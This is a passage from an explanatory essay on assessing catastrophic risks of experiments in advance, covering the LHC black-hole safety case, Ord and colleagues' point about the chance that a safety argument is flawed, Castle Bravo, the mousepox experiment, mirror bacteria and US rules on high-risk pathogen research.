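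3. Suppose they are stable and neutral after all. How fast they grow then depends on how gravity behaves over very short distances. If it departs from the familiar law only below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. If it departs at longer distances, the growth could be fast, but cosmic rays would also have planted black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Those stars would have died young, and astronomers can see old ones.

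A disaster would need all three stages to fail. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk.

The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without producing any sign of a black hole. Physicists still don't know how gravity behaves at the shortest distances, so this hazard also involved a missing rule, which no amount of computing would have supplied. Giddings and Mangano assessed the hazard without that rule by finding places where cosmic rays had already caused comparable collisions billions of years earlier. In a sense, their assessment still depended on the experiment having been run.

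Each new collider needs its own analysis, because the comparison with cosmic rays gets weaker at higher energies, which fewer cosmic rays reach. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did this analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out charged stable black holes. For neutral ones, they worked out which theories would let a black hole grow large within the lifetime of the Solar System, then tested those theories against the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars.

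### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, A is the statement that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. In the example, P(X | A) is one in a billion, the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

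The formula follows from the basic laws of probability, so only the numbers put into it are open to dispute. The chance that an argument is flawed can at least be compared with past records. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This probably understates the rate of serious errors, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

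Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully by splitting an argument into three parts: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. All three must be adequate for the argument to be sound. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Each part has failed in real science. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

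Physicists have made a comparable mistake about a collider. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which started up in 2000, would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might turn the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

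The analysis did have a subtler flaw. It counted the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such disasters are rare. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if planets were destroyed all the time, the only people left to observe anything would be on the few that survived, and they too would see a planet with a long and peaceful past.

Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date the Earth formed. If disasters destroyed planets frequently, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before many disasters had time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late. Combining this with the earlier physics, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Their result supported the original conclusion that the collider was safe, but it had already been running for five years on the basis of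 a faulty argument.

Under the formula, Mangano's 10^-40 is useless as an estimate of the LHC's real risk, since nobody can be anywhere near that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

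That chance of disaster given a flaw is the weak point in their own argument, because nobody has a way to measure it. Keeping their first example and changing only this number gives very different results:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

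For the LHC, a figure well below 0.15% seems defensible, because a mistake in the safety case would not be enough to endanger the Earth. Gravity would also have to be unusual enough for the collider to make black holes, and those would have to be stable, neutral and fast-growing. Ord and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

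They also show that finding several independent arguments reduces the problem. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. They praise the LHC case for its stages, although stages by the same two physicists are surely not fully independent. The analysis of strange matter was a single chain of 30 steps, so it fails if any step is wrong.

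### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The designers knew the test was dangerous but underestimated how dangerous. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. According to Ord and colleagues, it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

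Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the general theory but had left out a process it allows. Among sources of ignorance, this comes closest to a missing rule. Nobody in 1954 could have calculated from basic theory exactly how lithium-7 would behave, so a faster computer with the same assumptions would have produced the same wrong forecast. The harm also depended on a condition, the wind, which carried fallout towards people.

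Physicists could have learned the missing fact before Castle Bravo by studying in a laboratory how a small sample of lithium responds to fast neutrons. Instead, they learned about the hazard from the test itself. The case therefore does not support the claim that nobody could have judged the test beforehand, but it is good evidence that experts can leave out something important even when the stakes are high and their theory is mature.

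The Castle Bravo yield estimate and the calculation about igniting the air both came from Los Alamos, but they had different aims. Konopinski and his colleagues looked for an upper limit and exaggerated every uncertain quantity. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the actual yield, so it was natural to leave out a process that seemed unimportant. Their central estimate was too low by a factor of about 2.5. In the worst case for the atmosphere, losses exceeded gains by a factor of only 1.6, so an omission of the same size there could have used up the narrowest margin. The planet would still have been safe, because no bomb could come close to those conditions.

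### A virus for controlling mice

In 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra reported an experiment on mousepox, a viral disease of mice that people don't catch. They wanted to control mouse plagues by making a virus that would leave the animals infertile. The virus they made killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and about half of the vaccinated mice.

The virus was no threat to people, but critics worried that somebody might use the published result to make a related human virus, such as smallpox, more dangerous. They questioned whether the journal should have printed it.

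Whether the result was foreseeable is disputed. Later that year, in the same journal, the immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that it was, because earlier studies of related viruses had suggested the same outcome. If they are right, the missing rule about how the virus would affect immunity was already in the literature, and a reviewer who knew those papers could have warned of the danger before the experiment started.

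It is hard to settle the dispute in favour of those who called the result foreseeable, because they wrote after it was public, and a result seems more plausible once it is known. "Foreseeable" can also refer to several different forecasts. An expert might have expected the modified virus to cause worse disease without expecting it to kill vaccinated animals, which was the more alarming outcome. A fair test would have been to show outside immunologists the plan in advance and ask each of them how probable each outcome was, but apparently nobody did.

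Even on the view most favourable to Jackson and his colleagues, the experiment shows only that they didn't foresee the result. It might support the third reading, that nobody could have judged this direction beforehand, but only if Müllbacher and Lobigs were wrong about the earlier studies. It doesn't support the fourth, because a reviewer who expected no particular result could still have said that altering a virus has some chance of making it more dangerous.

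### Organisms that nobody has built

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each main type, for example left-handed building blocks in proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, and estimates of the time needed to make one range from 10 to 50 years, according to *The story of mirror life* (2025). Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, considers it quite far off but adds "who knows?" if only a few of the steps prove hard.

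In December 2024, Szostak and 37 co-authors argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic and that nobody should create them unless strong evidence shows they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food outside a laboratory, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, describes the warning as being about an existential risk to humanity.

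The group reached this judgement entirely from existing knowledge of immunity, ecology and the chemistry of mirror molecules. Its members worked out what would follow if somebody built a bacterium from those molecules. They do not know some of the rules, such as how well a real immune system would cope, or some of the conditions, such as how much usable food a mirror bacterium would find in soil or in a body.

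Other scientists replied in print that too many of these questions remain open. They disagree about how soon anyone could make such an organism, how the dangers compare with the benefits, whether to impose a moratorium, and which areas it should cover. The scope matters because mirror molecules on their own may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Banning everything that might lead to the organism could stop work on these drugs, while banning only the organism need not.

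Ord and colleagues' formula applies to warnings as well as to assurances of safety. The argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous has many steps, and the organism might instead starve within a day. But allowing for error changes a warning much less than an assurance of safety. If an argument for a 10% chance of catastrophe has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument means no danger, the chance falls only to 8%. The same allowance can change an estimate of one in a billion by a factor of a thousand.

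*mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), a press release, announced that some members of Adamala's team planned meetings in France, Britain and Singapore during 2025 to examine the findings. In July 2026, the United States government made the firmest decision so far, prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Two months later, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the American rule, reported that no government had yet passed a law against such research.

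If mirror bacteria are dangerous, building one to find out would create the danger. Researchers can test parts of the argument that they are dangerous by using isolated mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. But if everyone follows the advice not to build a mirror bacterium, nobody will ever know for certain whether the advice was needed.

### Other ways to find the missing fact

In each of these cases, the judges lacked some fact about the world, but they could often look for it without running the full experiment.

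| Case | What the judges did not know | Where else they could look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Igniting the air | How readily nitrogen nuclei react | Nowhere in 1945, but an upper limit was enough |
| The LHC | How gravity behaves over very short distances | Old, dense stars |
| Castle Bravo | How much energy lithium-7 would add | Small samples in a laboratory |
| Mousepox | How the change would affect immunity | Earlier studies of related viruses, according to the critics |
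| Mirror bacteria | Whether they could survive and spread | Separate mirror molecules, for part of the answer |

None of the five hazards fits the case of irreducibility, in which the judges know all the rules and starting conditions but the outcome takes too long to compute. Three of them (the air, the LHC and Castle Bravo) also count against the third reading, because someone either judged the hazard correctly or could have come much closer with a cheaper experiment.

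These cases should not be used to calculate a success rate. People remember them because the stakes were enormous or because something went wrong, and nobody has a list of the ordinary experiments that someone checked for danger, or should have. Even without this selection problem, two correct judgements that the work was safe would be weak evidence. If such judgements failed 78% of the time, two in a row would still both be right about one time in 20.

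Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors weakens the evidence further. If the physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would be here to record the failure, so every surviving record of a judgement about the end of the world must describe a success. The reasons for trusting these all-clears therefore have to come almost entirely from the arguments themselves, including their upper limits and their evidence from old stars, rather than from the world's survival.

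Small surprises are also missing from the record, because a laboratory that makes a virus slightly more dangerous than expected, notices, and destroys it may never publish anything. The record also can't show that a warning was unnecessary if everyone obeyed it. Famous cases can show that people sometimes judge a hazard correctly beforehand and sometimes miss something that matters, but not how often they do either.

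The cases also come mostly from physics, where energy is conserved and an upper limit is often easy to calculate. Assessors of biological experiments seldom have such a limit, because organisms multiply. For a newly made organism, there may also be no natural evidence comparable to the old stars.

### What experts would "reasonably anticipate"

Funding agencies have to judge the hazards of biological experiments without waiting for proof. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how American rules on the most dangerous experiments developed after 2012 publications on making a highly virulent virus spread more easily.

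The May 2024 version of the policy relied on what researchers could "reasonably anticipate" (United States Government, 2024). An outcome met that standard if people with relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood", even if they were not highly confident that it would happen. The definition excluded outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

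This standard implicitly depends on the fourth reading being false, since it would be unworkable if experts couldn't give useful odds at all. The other three readings wouldn't make it unworkable, because it requires only rough odds from informed people, not a method that works for every experiment or an exact forecast for this one.

President Trump replaced the approach before it had a chance to work. In May 2025, he issued Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, at least until the government had revised the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* adds that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

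The new rule followed on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026), in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, divides the research in question into two groups:

- The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or weakening the protection that a vaccine gives, if the research could also do serious damage to society. Creating mirror organisms belongs here.
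- It may fund research that "could potentially" have one of these outcomes, but only after an independent panel has checked that the project doesn't belong in the first group.

Lead researchers must decide which group their project belongs to, if either, and confirm this in writing before they apply for money. The rule covers any biological agent, whereas the 2024 policy applied part of its oversight only to listed ones. The rule does not stop privately funded work, and the government says doing so would take new legislation.

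The policy keeps the old definition of "reasonably anticipated" word for word but now uses it to define "has the potential". It does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase determines whether a project is banned or only reviewed. A researcher who thinks an experiment has a 3% chance of making a virus more transmissible could honestly put it in either group.

Scientists have complained about this. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the ways of applying the rule "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026)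 quotes concerns that the limits will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The government gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to research institutions and until mid-January 2027 to finish implementing the policy.

Even a clearly worded threshold ignores the size of the possible harm if it depends only on likelihood. Suppose experts agree that an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of starting a pandemic that would kill ten million people. Most would call this highly unlikely, so under the 2024 definition nobody would "reasonably anticipate" it, yet the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. The physicists at Los Alamos and Geneva worried about far smaller probabilities because the possible loss was so large. "Substantial risk" could be read as taking the size of the harm into account, and it would be sensible for the guidance to say so explicitly.

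Both policies also cover unexpected results. The 2024 version includes the principle that research "can produce unanticipated results" and calls for institutions to keep reviewing it as it goes on. Under the much stricter 2026 version, if a project turns out at any time to meet the definition of the banned research, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, whatever anyone expected at the start. If they fail to recognise and report such a result, they can lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

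Under that rule, the Canberra team would presumably have had to stop when they saw that their virus killed vaccinated mice, whether or not they should have predicted this. A review might have kept the details out of print, but the virus would still have been in the freezer, and several people would have known how to make it again.
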